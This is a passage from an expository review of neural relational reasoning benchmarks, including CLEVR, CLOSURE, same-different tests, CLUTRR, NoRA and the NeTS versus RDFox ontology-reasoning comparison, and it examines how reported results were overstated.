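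On bAbI, the Relation Network treated each sentence as an object. It passed 18 of the 20 tasks, including induction, whose expected answers do not follow from the stories. It failed the two tasks that require chaining two and three supporting facts, with accuracies of about 92% and 84%. Santoro and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples per task and reported a single run.

They also simulated ten balls on a table, some joined by invisible springs or rigid links. From the balls' positions at 16 time steps, the Relation Network identified every link correctly in 93% of test scenes and counted the linked groups correctly in 95%. An ordinary network of similar size did no better than chance.

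### What the claim was, and what it became

In the Relation Network paper, "relational reasoning" means working out answers that depend on how several things relate to one another, as in its example of a child who proposes a race between the two trees in a park that are farthest apart. Santoro and colleagues call a Sort-of-CLEVR question relational if answering it requires the attributes of objects picked out by their relation to a reference object. This definition classifies questions but sets no standard for how a system reaches its answers. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the network can "implicitly discover and learn to reason about entities and their relations". They inferred that it reasons relationally from the fact that it answers questions that need relational reasoning.

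They also described the result as "super-human". Johnson and colleagues had measured human accuracy by giving 5,500 test questions to online workers and taking the majority vote of three workers on each. People scored worst on counting and on comparing numbers, at about 87%, but they can count to ten, so these errors were probably slips. The comparison shows that the network made fewer mistakes than people on questions from the generator that produced its 700,000 training questions.

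Others left out the caveats when they cited the result. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, cite the Relation Network's "superhuman performance" as an example of the "impressively flexible reasoning" of some deep networks. Santoro and colleagues had only speculated that their module provided a mechanism for flexible relational reasoning. Storrs and Kriegeskorte also quote two questions as typical of CLEVR, but one comes from Sort-of-CLEVR. Elsewhere, they warn that deep networks' intelligence is more fragile than humans'.

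### Familiar words in new combinations

By 2019, several networks had scored between 97% and 99% on CLEVR. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such networks could answer questions that combine CLEVR's vocabulary and phrases in ways that its generator never does. CLEVR contains phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never uses such a phrase in a comparison question or joins such phrases with "and" or "or". CLOSURE has seven families of these missing combinations, each with 3,600 test questions about ordinary CLEVR pictures. One of the questions is how many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object.

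Bahdanau and colleagues did not test the Relation Network itself. They did test two others, FiLM and MAC, that also learn from pictures, questions and answers alone. A third system, NS-VQA, uses neural networks to translate the question into a CLEVR program and the picture into a scene record, and an ordinary symbolic program then computes the answer. These are some of their mean accuracies in per cent:

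| | "Same as" phrase in a comparison | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| NS-VQA | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |
| MAC after 36 examples of each family | 80.7 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| NS-VQA after the same examples, with their programs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A comparison question has only two possible answers, so 66% is not far above guessing. All the systems did well on one of the seven families, in which the phrase contains a description of position. NS-VQA had scored 99.8% on CLEVR. It failed on CLOSURE because it translated questions into the wrong programs, and the symbolic part then applied its rules correctly to those programs. A system with a sound reasoner can therefore still be unreliable if a learned component supplies its premises or its question.

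### Same and different

Sameness is perhaps the simplest relation to test, because it does not depend on what either object looks like. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) objected that Sort-of-CLEVR has only twelve kinds of object, few enough to memorize. They trained a Relation Network to judge whether two of these objects were identical, leaving one combination of color and shape out of the training data. In one version, the network saw cyan circles and green squares but never a cyan square. On average, it did not transfer the judgment to the missing combination, even though it had seen the same color and shape in other objects.

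Kim and colleagues then generated pictures of small checkered patterns and labeled each picture both by whether its two patterns were identical and by whether they were side by side or one above the other. Convolutional networks learned the position task immediately in every run. On the same-different task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance once the patterns could appear anywhere in an area larger than 60 × 60 pixels, despite 20 million training pictures. Making the patterns larger did not cause this failure, although it allows far more distinct patterns. Kim and colleagues infer that the networks were building a separate detector for each arrangement of two positions. The Relation Network struggled too, as Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) also report in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*. A network that received each pattern through its own channel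 learned the same-different task easily.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that others cited these studies for too broad a claim, that feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, cannot learn the relation. Deeper networks then learned it, at least on new pictures from the program that generated the training set. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) tested whether this success extended to other kinds of drawing. They trained networks on outlines of random shapes and tested them on nine new sets, measuring how often a network gives a "same" picture a higher output than a "different" one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A Relation Network with a 50-layer front end scored above 0.9 on the original kind of picture and above 0.8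 on five of the new sets. It scored 0.7 or less on shapes drawn in random colors, on arrows and on bent lines. Training on nine of the ten sets and testing on the tenth helped, but every network still failed on the bent lines.

Results improved when networks started from better pretraining. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other, that had already trained on images with captions. They trained it further on pairs of abstract squiggles. It then scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on colored shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects, none of which had appeared in the further training. When the further training used photographs instead, the network scored only 50% on squiggles, because photographs can be matched by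 color and texture as well as by shape. These figures are medians of five runs, and one of the five runs trained on squiggles transferred much worse. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can also learn the relation through meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the network learns to pick up new ones quickly.

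Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, set vision aside and represented each object as a list of random numbers. They first showed that a very small network can compute equality exactly. For objects $a$ and $b$, its hidden units hold the positive parts of $a_k - b_k$ and of $b_k - a_k$ for each position $k$ in the lists, and their total is

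$$\sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

which is zero only if the lists are identical. They then trained ordinary networks on examples and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the networks learned equality, "or at least how to simulate that relation with near perfect accuracy". The result depends on how the objects are coded. If each object has a dedicated input unit, the parameters attached to a new object's unit have never been trained, and the output is unpredictable.

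### Newer visual tests

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests that combine images and language, still describes CLEVR as a way to diagnose compositional visual reasoning. Newer tests vary the rule as well as the objects. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* introduces SimplifiedRPM, based on the Raven's matrices used in intelligence testing. A network sees a row of three panels that follows a rule, such as constant shape with varying number and position, and must choose which of two other rows follows the same rule. Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to an attribute, so experimenters can examine whether a network handles a relation apart from particular drawings. Finding a rule from one example is induction, because the example does not entail the rule. A high score would be evidence of a useful general skill, but a different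 skill from deriving what given premises entail.

### Is a comparison a step of inference?

The Relation Network resembles the matching step of forward chaining, which pairs the fact that Mary holds the apple with the fact about where Mary is. But forward chaining reuses its conclusions in later rounds, whereas the Relation Network compares every pair of objects once and adds up the results, without using any result in a further comparison.

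Comparing pairs of objects is enough to find a rubber thing the size of the yellow cylinder. It is less suited to finding a cylinder to the left of a brown thing that is to the left of a sphere, because no single pair contains all three objects. The function $f$ must recover the chain from the sum of $g$'s outputs over all pairs. Comparing triples would take 262,144 evaluations of $g$ for 64 cells. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out that the number grows as $n^r$ for relations among $r$ of $n$ objects. On this view, the Relation Network is a good architecture for comparison, but calling its operation inference overstates what it does.

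The simplicity of a learned comparison is no argument against calling it reasoning, because logic is also made of simple operations. Every function in a CLEVR program is trivial, and so is checking that two facts name the same person. But an operation in logic keeps its meaning wherever it occurs, and a learned one may not. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with a neural module network, which has a separate trained module for each function in a CLEVR program and connects the modules in the program's order. Even when they supplied the correct programs, one established design scored 44.8% on the CLOSURE questions joined by "or", so its modules did not work reliably outside the arrangements used in training. A new design, whose modules pass each other a short list of numbers instead of a large block, scored 91.5%.

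A network can also apply a learned comparison to its own results. Geiger and colleagues took a network trained only to detect whether two objects are equal and reused it, without further training, on pairs of pairs. The network compared the objects in each pair, then compared the two results to determine whether both pairs showed the same relation.

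## CLUTRR and NoRA: inferring family relations

Working out how two distant relatives are related means combining family relations repeatedly. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built on this task. Each item pairs a short story about a family with two of its members whose relationship the story does not state. The network must pick the relationship from a list of 22 kinship terms, such as niece or father-in-law. The networks train on stories with at most four links between the two people and are tested on stories with up to ten.

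### Composing a chain

The CLUTRR generator starts with a random family tree and sixteen rules, and picks one relation in the tree as the answer. It then works backwards, repeatedly replacing a relation with two others that together imply it, until there are enough facts for the story. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of one, two or three facts, and the generator joins these to make longer stories. It draws the names at random, so they don't help a model guess the answer.

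In one published story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. How is Jim related to Brett? Write child(X, Y) for "Y is a child of X", and read the other relations in the same direction. The chain from Brett to Jim is then child, sibling, child, and two of the sixteen rules solve it:

$$\mathrm{child}(X, Y) \leftarrow \mathrm{child}(X, Z) \wedge \mathrm{sibling}(Z, Y)$$

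$$\mathrm{grand}(X, Y) \leftarrow \mathrm{child}(X, Z) \wedge \mathrm{child}(Z, Y)$$

Boyd is the brother of Brett's son, so the first rule implies that Boyd is Brett's child. The second rule implies that Jim is Brett's grandchild. Jim is male, so the answer is "grandson".

The order of the steps matters. A program that starts from the other end finds that Jim is Frank's nephew but can go no further, because none of the sixteen rules covers a child's nephew.

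Suppose Jim also has a sister, Ann, and Ann has a brother, Tom. The chain from Brett to Tom has five links, more than any training story has, but it needs only one more rule (a grandchild's sibling is a grandchild), applied twice. Sinha and colleagues call the number of links the number of reasoning steps, but a chain of ten links takes nine rule applications.

Some of the rules are true only of simplified families. Under one rule, a child's uncle is the parent's sibling, though he could be the other parent's brother. The answer therefore follows from the story and these sixteen rules, but not always from the story and ordinary knowledge of families. The network never receives the rules and has to learn them from the training examples.

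Sinha and colleagues also made the test stories new by keeping a fifth of the paraphrases and a tenth of the possible rule combinations out of the training set. Crowd workers, who spent less than a minute and a half per story on average, were right on 85% of the two-link stories and 41% of the six-link ones. Trained evaluators with unlimited time got every story right.

### Reading the story

Some of the early networks read the story as text. The other kind, a graph attention network, received the family links directly as a diagram, with people as points and relations as labeled lines. It represents each person with a list of numbers, which it repeatedly updates using the lists of the people linked to them.

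When the chains had two or three links in both training and testing, the graph network scored 100%. The best text network, built on the pretrained language model BERT, scored 67%, and the Relation Network, which had reached 95.5% on CLEVR, scored 49%. Every network got steadily worse as the chains got longer. Sinha and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same paraphrases in training and testing, and the text networks roughly caught up with the graph network. Most of the gap therefore came from unfamiliar wording rather than difficulty composing relations.

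Adding facts that the answer did not need helped one model and hurt another. One text network's score rose from 58% to 76% when the test stories contained an extra, longer route between the relatives. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the additional sentences supplied cues, for instance about someone's gender. The same addition cut the graph network's score from 100% to 24%, but the network reached 98% after training on such stories.

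Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, separated reading from inference. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, converted each story into logical facts after seeing a few sample translations. A solver for answer set programming, the rule language that Mitra and Baral used on bAbI, then derived the answer from these facts and a set of handwritten kinship rules. The system needed no training on CLUTRR. Yang and colleagues tested it on the stories with superfluous facts but not on longer chains, since a logic program handles any combination of its rules.

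On the original data, the system scored 68.5% on stories without superfluous facts, much less than Yang and colleagues expected. They traced the low scores mostly to errors in the paraphrases and the generated family trees. Sinha's team had since released new generator code that removed some of these errors. Yang and colleagues used it to produce 400 new stories, 100 in each of four categories, and the system answered 363 correctly.

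They then examined each of the 37 failures. In 21 cases GPT-3 had misread a sentence. For example, it took "Watt and Celestine asked their mother, if they could go play in the pool" to mean that one of the two was the other's mother. The other 16 were mistakes in the data. One answer key listed Bruno as Maryann's uncle, though the story described him as her son. The symbolic part caused none of the failures, as with the CLEVR system that translated questions into programs.

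### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect reader and reasoner would probably score no more than about 96% on those 400 stories, because at least 16 of them have a faulty key or contradict themselves. There could be more such stories, since Yang and colleagues checked only those on which their system and the key disagreed. If one system scores 97% on such a test and another 95%, the difference does not show that the first reasons better. It could come from a few lucky guesses on faulty items or from training on data with the same faults.

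StepGame, a benchmark about the relative positions of objects, shows the second effect. Yang and colleagues compared their system's answers with the answer key on 1,000 test items and found 108 disagreements. The key was wrong in 107 of them. For example, one story puts J to the right of Y, but the key gives "right" as the position of Y relative to J. A program that made no mistakes would therefore agree with the key on about 89% of these items.

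On the simplest StepGame stories, which have one link, a trained network called SynSup scored 98.6% and the GPT-3 system scored 92.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute SynSup's lead to its having learned the answer key's mistakes from the training set, which the same generator had produced. SynSup was less reliable on stories with four links, where it scored 79.1% and the GPT-3 system scored 93.8%.

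The faults in the data may also explain some of the text networks' shortfall in the 2019 results. Yang and colleagues' system, with correct rules, scored 68.5% on the original stories, about the same as the best text network's 67%. The graph network never read the paraphrases, so errors in them could not lower its score.

### Ten links after training on four

Later work on longer chains mostly used the graph version of CLUTRR, which gives the model the family relations directly instead of in a story. Two designs came close to solving this version.

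Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, built Conditional Theorem Provers, which search backwards from the question. To prove that Morty is Rick's grandchild, a symbolic program would look up the rule for grandchildren and then try to prove its two conditions, that Rick has some child Z and that Z has the child Morty. The neural version represents each relation as a list of numbers and scores the match between two relations from 0 to 1 by how similar their lists are. A proof gets the score of its worst match, and a question gets the score of its best proof. An earlier design was slow because it tried every rule at every step. Conditional Theorem Provers instead use a small trained network that takes the relation to be proved and generates the two relations to search for next.

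Minervini and colleagues could translate the learned numbers back into rules. The trained provers had learned, for example, that a child's child is a grandchild and that a spouse's child is one's own child. The second rule is false for some stepfamilies, but it is one of the generator's sixteen rules. The provers' steps have the form of logical inference, but because the provers accept partial matches, they can take a step that a symbolic program would reject, and their conclusions are not guaranteed to follow.

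The edge transformer, which Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) introduced in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, keeps a list of numbers $x_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of people. Each layer updates the pair $(i, j)$ by going through every possible intermediary $l$:

$$a_{ij} = W \sum_{l} \alpha_{ilj}\,\big(V_1 x_{il} \odot V_2 x_{lj}\big)$$

$W$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are trained tables of numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weight $\alpha_{ilj}$ is large when the network's representation of $(i, l)$ fits well with its representation of $(l, j)$. Bergen and colleagues modeled this on the step in logic programming that finds a value for the shared placeholder Z. The Relation Network compares every pair once, but an edge transformer repeats its operation, eight times for CLUTRR, using the same parameters each time. Each layer can join two results from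 the previous layer, so four layers are enough in principle to span sixteen links.

Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, collected results for networks that had trained on chains of two to four links. Their table includes R5 and NCRL, two programs that pick a path between the two people and shorten it step by step, and their own network, EpiGNN. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

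| | 5 links | 8 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 99 | 71 | 68 |
| LSTM that reads the links as a list | 98 | 84 | 78 |
| Edge transformer | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| Conditional Theorem Prover (best version) | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| NCRL | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| R5 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| EpiGNN (best version) | 99 | 99 | 98 |

The networks score nearly the same on chains of five links but are 30 points apart at ten. Sinha and colleagues used 100 test stories per length, so a one-point difference between the best systems is about one story. The table is good evidence of systematic generalisation, because the leading networks learned rules from short chains and applied them correctly in chains more than twice as long.

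### Why one path is enough

Every one of CLUTRR's sixteen rules has the same shape:

$$r(X, Z) \leftarrow r_1(X, Y) \wedge r_2(Y, Z)$$

The rule replaces two links that meet at Y with one. Khalid and Schockaert prove that when all the rules have this form, the facts entail a relation between two people exactly when the rules can shorten a single path between them, pair by pair, to that relation. This is because every derived link comes from two links laid end to end. If either of these was itself derived, it came from two more, and so on down to links that the story states. Those stated links therefore form an unbroken path from the first person to the second.

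All the rules therefore fit in a small table. Ignoring gender, CLUTRR has ten basic relations, which form 100 ordered pairs, and sixteen of these pairs have an entry. A network that composes adjacent links only has to learn these entries.

The successful designs work that way. In a Conditional Theorem Prover, the positions of X, Y and Z in the rule are fixed in advance, and training only decides which relations fill the slots. R5 and NCRL choose one path and collapse it. For each person, EpiGNN keeps a probability distribution over their possible relations to the person in the question, and it combines these distributions using a learned table of compositions. When Khalid and Schockaert removed the requirement that these values form probability distributions, average accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 99% to 36%. When they replaced the composition table with a more general function, it fell to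 29%.

It is legitimate to build the form of the answer into a network, just as people supply a symbolic reasoner with its procedure, but doing so changes what a score near 100% shows. Training found the sixteen entries, which is an achievement, but the designers supplied the idea that the answer comes from joining adjacent links on a path. That idea works on every CLUTRR problem, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a network that can learn rules in general from one that can only fill in a table of compositions.

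Khalid and Schockaert took a first step beyond this with two benchmarks about space and time, which later work calls STaR. In these benchmarks, a single path often leaves several possibilities open, so a program must combine paths. If meeting A overlaps meeting B (A starts first and ends while B is still going on) and B overlaps C in the same way, A may end before C starts, end exactly when C starts, or overlap C. Suppose A also overlaps D, and D takes place entirely within C. This second path alone allows A to overlap C, start with C and end earlier, or take place within C. The only possibility that both paths allow is that A overlaps C.

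R5 and NCRL cannot handle such problems because they rely on a single path. Conditional Theorem Provers cannot represent that exactly one of the relations must hold. The edge transformer did well on most of the problems, though less well on the hardest, and the best EpiGNN did better. But each piece of evidence in these problems is still a path between the two entities in the question.

### Facts that lie off the path

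*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA (Non-Path Reasoning with Ambiguous Facts), a benchmark that does not follow this pattern. NoRA has 284 rules about families, schools, workplaces and homes, and its stories contain 20 to 50 people and places and 30 to 75 facts. As in CLUTRR, networks must learn the rules from examples. Several relations can hold between the same two people, since an aunt can also be a maternal aunt, and an answer is correct only if it names all of these relations and no others.

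In one of their examples, Sean is Daisy's parent and Lee's brother. A brother is male, so Sean is Daisy's father. But Lee is not on any path from Sean to Daisy, so a program that looks only at such paths can infer only that Sean is Daisy's parent.

A derivation can also leave the pattern without leaving the path. Lola is Ram's parent, and Ram goes to school with Irfan. Do Irfan and Lola live in the same place? The NoRA rules answer in six steps:

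1. Ram and Irfan are schoolmates, so Ram lives in the same place as Irfan.
2. Therefore Irfan lives in the same place as Ram.
3. Ram has a schoolmate, so Ram is under age.
4. Lola is the parent of someone under age, so Lola lives in the same place as Ram.
5. Therefore Ram lives in the same place as Lola.
6. Irfan lives with Ram and Ram with Lola, so Irfan lives in the same place as Lola.

The story has only two links, but the derivation uses the one between the schoolmates twice, once to infer where Ram lives and once to infer his age. A network that composes adjacent links in a single pass along the path cannot use that link a second time.

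Some facts in NoRA are ambiguous. In one story, Mary's child John lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Mary's colleague Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, and Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul. John is at school, so he is underage. Underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues live in the same place, so Bob lives in Rome too, and a rule that nobody lives in two places excludes Paris. The rules don't determine whether Eve's parent is Ann or Paul. The answer for Mary and Rome is "lives in", and the answer for Eve and Ann is empty. As with entailment in general, a relation counts only if it holds under every reading that is consistent with the rules.

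Das and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem in four ways:

- Depth is the number of rule applications in the shortest derivation. This counts every application, so Krötzsch's common-ancestor example would have a depth of seven on this measure rather than four.
- Width is the number of different derivations that someone would need to go through all the readings of the ambiguous facts, including the derivations that rule a reading out.
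- Backtrack load is the number of steps divided by the number of entities involved. It is below 1 for a chain like CLUTRR's and 2 for the three people in the story about Lola.
- Off-path edge count is the number of stated links that the derivation uses but that lie on no path between the two people in the question. It is 1 for Sean and Daisy.

Each measure has a weakness. Depth and backtrack load depend on how the rules are written, and the off-path count is zero for the story about Lola. The training problems go up to depth 6, width 5, backtrack load 1.5 and two off-path links. Each test set exceeds one of these limits.

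### From 0.900 to 0.037

These are the exact-match scores of networks that trained on stories with ambiguous facts:

| | Like the training problems | Deeper | Wider | Higher backtrack load | Three or more off-path links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, all relations of a pair | 0.900 | 0.493 | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.037 |
| Edge transformer, one relation per pair | 0.885 | 0.741 | 0.703 | 0.245 | 0.060 |
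| Relation-aware transformer | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.668 | 0.540 | 0.028 |
| EpiGNN (best version) | 0.520 | 0.604 | 0.491 | 0.156 | 0.009 |

The first two rows differ in how the network takes in several stated relations between the same two people. It either averages them or keeps just one. Das and colleagues left out R5, NCRL and the Conditional Theorem Provers, which are unsuitable for these problems or too slow.

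The edge transformer's design does not restrict it to paths, and it had trained on problems with one or two off-path links. Yet with three or more, it answered only about one problem in 27 correctly (0.037). This exact-match score overstates the failure because it gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, a network that outputs only "aunt" when the key has "aunt" and "maternal aunt" has found the relation that follows from the path but missed the one that needs off-path links. On a version of the F1 score that gives partial credit, the same network reached 0.504.

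The scores on deeper problems overstate the networks' ability, because Das and colleagues sampled the stories at random, and deep problems in random stories usually have few off-path links. When they compared problems of equal backtrack load and width, the edge transformer's accuracy fell from above 0.8 at depth 4 to between 0.2 and 0.6 at depth 6, which is still within the training range.

They also made a second version, NoRA 1.1, that assembles every test problem from pieces of training problems, so a network that has learned the pieces and can combine them can solve every one. The networks still did badly off the path, so missing knowledge of the rules does not explain their failure. The ranking changed with a different set of 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases, where the best EpiGNN scored 0.772 on the off-path test and the edge transformers scored just under 0.5.

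### Right answers by a shorter way

Ambiguity should make problems harder, so Das and colleagues were puzzled that the edge transformer in the first row of the table scored 0.785 on problems of high backtrack load with ambiguous facts and only 0.056 on those without them. Most of the ambiguous problems turned out not to require the network to deal with the ambiguity.

In one story, either Sean or Shah is Rob's colleague, but Shah is underage and so cannot be anyone's colleague. The network can ignore this ambiguity when asked how Rob is related to Daisy, because the other facts already make him her brother. To answer where Rob lives, it has to rule Shah out, because Rob lives in the same place as his colleague. Das et al. found that only 390 of the 6,452 problems in the test set for width require resolving such an ambiguity. The edge transformer scored 51% on those and 81% on the rest.

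Ignoring the ambiguity, which they call a shortcut, gives a valid derivation in the story about Rob and Daisy, because whatever follows from the definite facts alone also holds under every consistent reading of the ambiguous ones. The measure of width was flawed because it counted steps that no proof of the answer needs. The score on "wider" problems therefore shows little about whether networks can handle ambiguity.

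Das and colleagues also tested o3, a 2025 language model from OpenAI that writes out intermediate steps before answering. They gave it all the rules, two worked examples and only unambiguous stories, so it had to apply rules but not learn them. It was nearly perfect on problems without off-path links. With three such links its accuracy dropped sharply, and at depth 7 it got none right. When they asked it to list the rules it had used, it gave mostly relevant ones but left many out.

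o3 did slightly better again at greater depths, which should not happen if depth measures difficulty. Every problem it solved at a depth above 9 involved siblings of siblings. NoRA has no rule that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, so deriving this takes at least four steps through a shared parent. o3 had learned about families from ordinary text and could do it in one step. Das and colleagues changed some of the rules in NoRA 1.1 to prevent this shortcut.

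The test of o3 is better evidence about rule-following than the tests of trained networks, because o3 had all the premises. But language models have advanced so much since 2025 that o3's failures are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do on the same problems.

### The same rules from another generator

*Project Auto-World* (2026), the newest study of NoRA, uses later language models to write problems, which edge transformers again try to solve. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to write programs that generate stories from the NoRA rules. In a separate experiment, another language model proposed generators, the researchers measured how badly an edge transformer did on the resulting stories, and the model then improved on the generators that had produced the hardest ones. No story had more than eight people or places.

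Five of Claude's generators follow the same rules and differ only in how they choose the facts. One starts from a few family templates. An edge transformer trained on its stories scored 98% on new stories from the same generator but between 1% and 26% on stories from the other four, even though those problems were also small. Stories from the generator most useful for training gave 96% on new stories of the same kind and between 19% and 58% on the others.

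After the researchers trained the network on a mixture of examples from thirteen sources, the automatic search had trouble finding stories that the network got wrong. A coding agent, a language model that could run its own experiments over many rounds, had more success. Even after further training on problems that the search had generated against it, the network scored only 57% on the agent's stories.

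The researchers then checked whether depth, backtrack load and off-path links could predict which problems a network would get wrong. For many of the new problems, these measures predicted little. One such problem has only five people, and the question is whether one of them is another's grandfather. Every network in that part of the analysis got it wrong, although its off-path count is zero. To solve it, a program must first infer that someone is female, which the story does not state. The off-path count misses this step because it covers only stated links. Adding a count of inferred off-path links improved the predictions somewhat.

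## Ontology reasoning: neural networks against RDFox

The networks in the CLUTRR and NoRA experiments answered questions about at most a few dozen people and places. Organisations with large databases often want every conclusion that follows from millions of facts and a fixed set of rules. Symbolic programs already derive these conclusions exactly, so this is a good task for comparing the correctness and speed of a neural network with those of a symbolic reasoner. In 2017 and 2018 Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, who had objected to the informal use of "reasoning", made that comparison with two networks of their own.

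### Rules, facts and materialisation

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of a subject that lists the classes and relations a database may use and states rules about them. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) gives the example of a university ontology with the rules that every undergraduate is a student and that if one person is a classmate of another, the second is also a classmate of the first. Facts, such as that Alex is an undergraduate and that Mary teaches Alex, are separate, so many databases can use the same ontology. The standard language for ontologies is OWL, the Web Ontology Language. It has several versions, and reasoning can take longer in the more expressive ones. A program can translate one of the simpler versions, OWL 2 RL, into Datalog rules.

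A database system can apply the rules each time a user asks a question, or it can derive all the conclusions in advance and store them. The second approach, called materialisation, runs forward chaining until it produces no new conclusions, after which the system can answer questions without the rules.

RDFox, a program from Oxford, materialises on several threads that run at the same time. Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Parallel Materialisation of Datalog Programs in Centralised, Main-Memory RDF Systems*. A thread takes an unprocessed fact, for example isAt(mary, kitchen), and finds the rules with a condition that the fact fits. This fact fits the second condition of the rule about held objects, so the thread looks up what Mary holds and adds isAt(apple, kitchen) unless the database already contains it. The lookup covers only facts earlier in the list, so the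 program never makes the same match twice. If holds(mary, apple) comes later, a thread makes the match when it reaches that fact. Motik and colleagues prove that the program always ends with the same facts as ordinary forward chaining.

Reasoning time depends heavily on the rules. A copy of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, started with 112.7 million facts, and applying its 7,258 rules raised this to 118.3 million in 143 seconds on one thread. Adding 75 rules, including one that makes two football players teammates if they play for the same team, raised the total to 1.5 billion facts and the time to more than two and a half hours.

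RDFox derives exactly the conclusions that follow from its Datalog rules, but some ontologies contain axioms that Datalog can't express. For these, Motik and colleagues used two sets of rules. One is weaker than the ontology, so RDFox derives only conclusions that follow from the ontology but may miss some. The other is stronger, so RDFox misses none but may also derive conclusions that don't follow.

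### The speed claim of 2017

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2017), in *Deep Learning for Ontology Reasoning*, wrote that their network could "easily compete with, or even outperform, existing logic-based reasoners" and was up to two orders of magnitude faster than RDFox. Their system, NeTS, gives each individual in the database a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then picks facts and uses each one to update the embedding of an individual that the fact mentions. If relation $R$ links the individuals with embeddings $x$ and $y$, the new value of $x$ is

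$$x + U_R\, f\big(x^{T} W_R\, y + V_R\, y\big)$$

where $U_R$, $V_R$ and $W_R$ are tables of trained numbers for that relation and $f$ is a function that keeps values within a fixed range. Every term after the first contains $y$, so an individual's embedding changes only because of the others it is related to. Further trained layers compute from the finished embeddings which classes an individual belongs to and which relations hold between two individuals.

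The NeTS experiments used DBpedia, Claros, which is a catalogue of archaeological objects, and two artificial databases about universities, LUBM and UOBM. The RDFox times come from the 2014 paper, not from new runs. The table gives the materialisation times in seconds and adds the 2014 results on 32 threads, which the NeTS paper left out.

| | NeTS | RDFox, one thread | RDFox, 32 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
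| Claros | 28 | 2,062 | 127 |
| DBpedia | 69 | 143 | 24 |
| LUBM, weaker rules | 52 | 71 | 7 |
| UOBM, stronger rules | 11 | 2,501 | 168 |

The claim that NeTS is two orders of magnitude faster than RDFox is based on Claros and UOBM. On the other two databases, NeTS was at most about twice as fast as RDFox on one thread, and RDFox on 32 threads was several times faster than NeTS. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz note that NeTS had about half as many processors and half as much memory as RDFox, but RDFox used only one thread in the runs they copied, while NeTS did nearly all its arithmetic on a graphics processor. They also list an RDFox time of 467 seconds for UOBM with the weaker rules. Motik and colleagues measured that time on a version of UOBM with 254.8 million facts, more than a hundred times as many as the version NeTS processed.

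The times for NeTS leave out training, which took three to four days for each database. On Claros, NeTS saves about 2,030 seconds per run compared with RDFox on one thread, so it takes about 130 runs to save as much time as three days of training used. Compared with RDFox on 32 threads, it takes about 2,600 runs. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz argue that training belongs to setting up the system, because the trained parameters depend on the ontology and remain usable when the facts change, as they often do. This is reasonable for a database whose rules stay the same. But RDFox doesn't have to start again after every change either, because it can update an existing materialisation, as Nenov, Piro and colleagues describe in *RDFox*.

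NeTS also handled a smaller task. To have enough training data, its designers kept only classes and relations that appear for at least 5% of the individuals. For DBpedia, this left 12 of 349 classes and 16 of 13,616 relations. They also used Pellet, a symbolic reasoner, to compute the conclusions NeTS trained on, and the reported times exclude that step.

"Materialisation" also refers to different work in the two systems. RDFox stores every conclusion in the database, while NeTS produces embeddings and computes a conclusion only when a user asks for it. Claros has 6.5 million individuals, so listing all the conclusions about a single relation would require NeTS to score about 42 trillion ordered pairs.

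Finally, NeTS makes errors, with an average F1 score between 0.94 and 0.96 on the four databases. If precision and recall are both 0.94, then six of every hundred facts it outputs are false, and it misses six of every hundred true ones. A user who can accept such errors in exchange for quick answers about common relations might prefer NeTS. But a speed comparison between an exact program and an approximate one needs to state how much error is allowed, because a program can run faster by leaving out answers.

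Singh and colleagues nevertheless summarize the results as improvements over RDFox in both predictive performance and time. RDFox makes no prediction errors on its own rules, so a neural network can improve only on its time, and whether it does depends on the conditions above. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz themselves were more cautious a year later, writing that even the best learned models could not yet compete with symbolic ones under certain conditions.

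### The Recursive Reasoning Network

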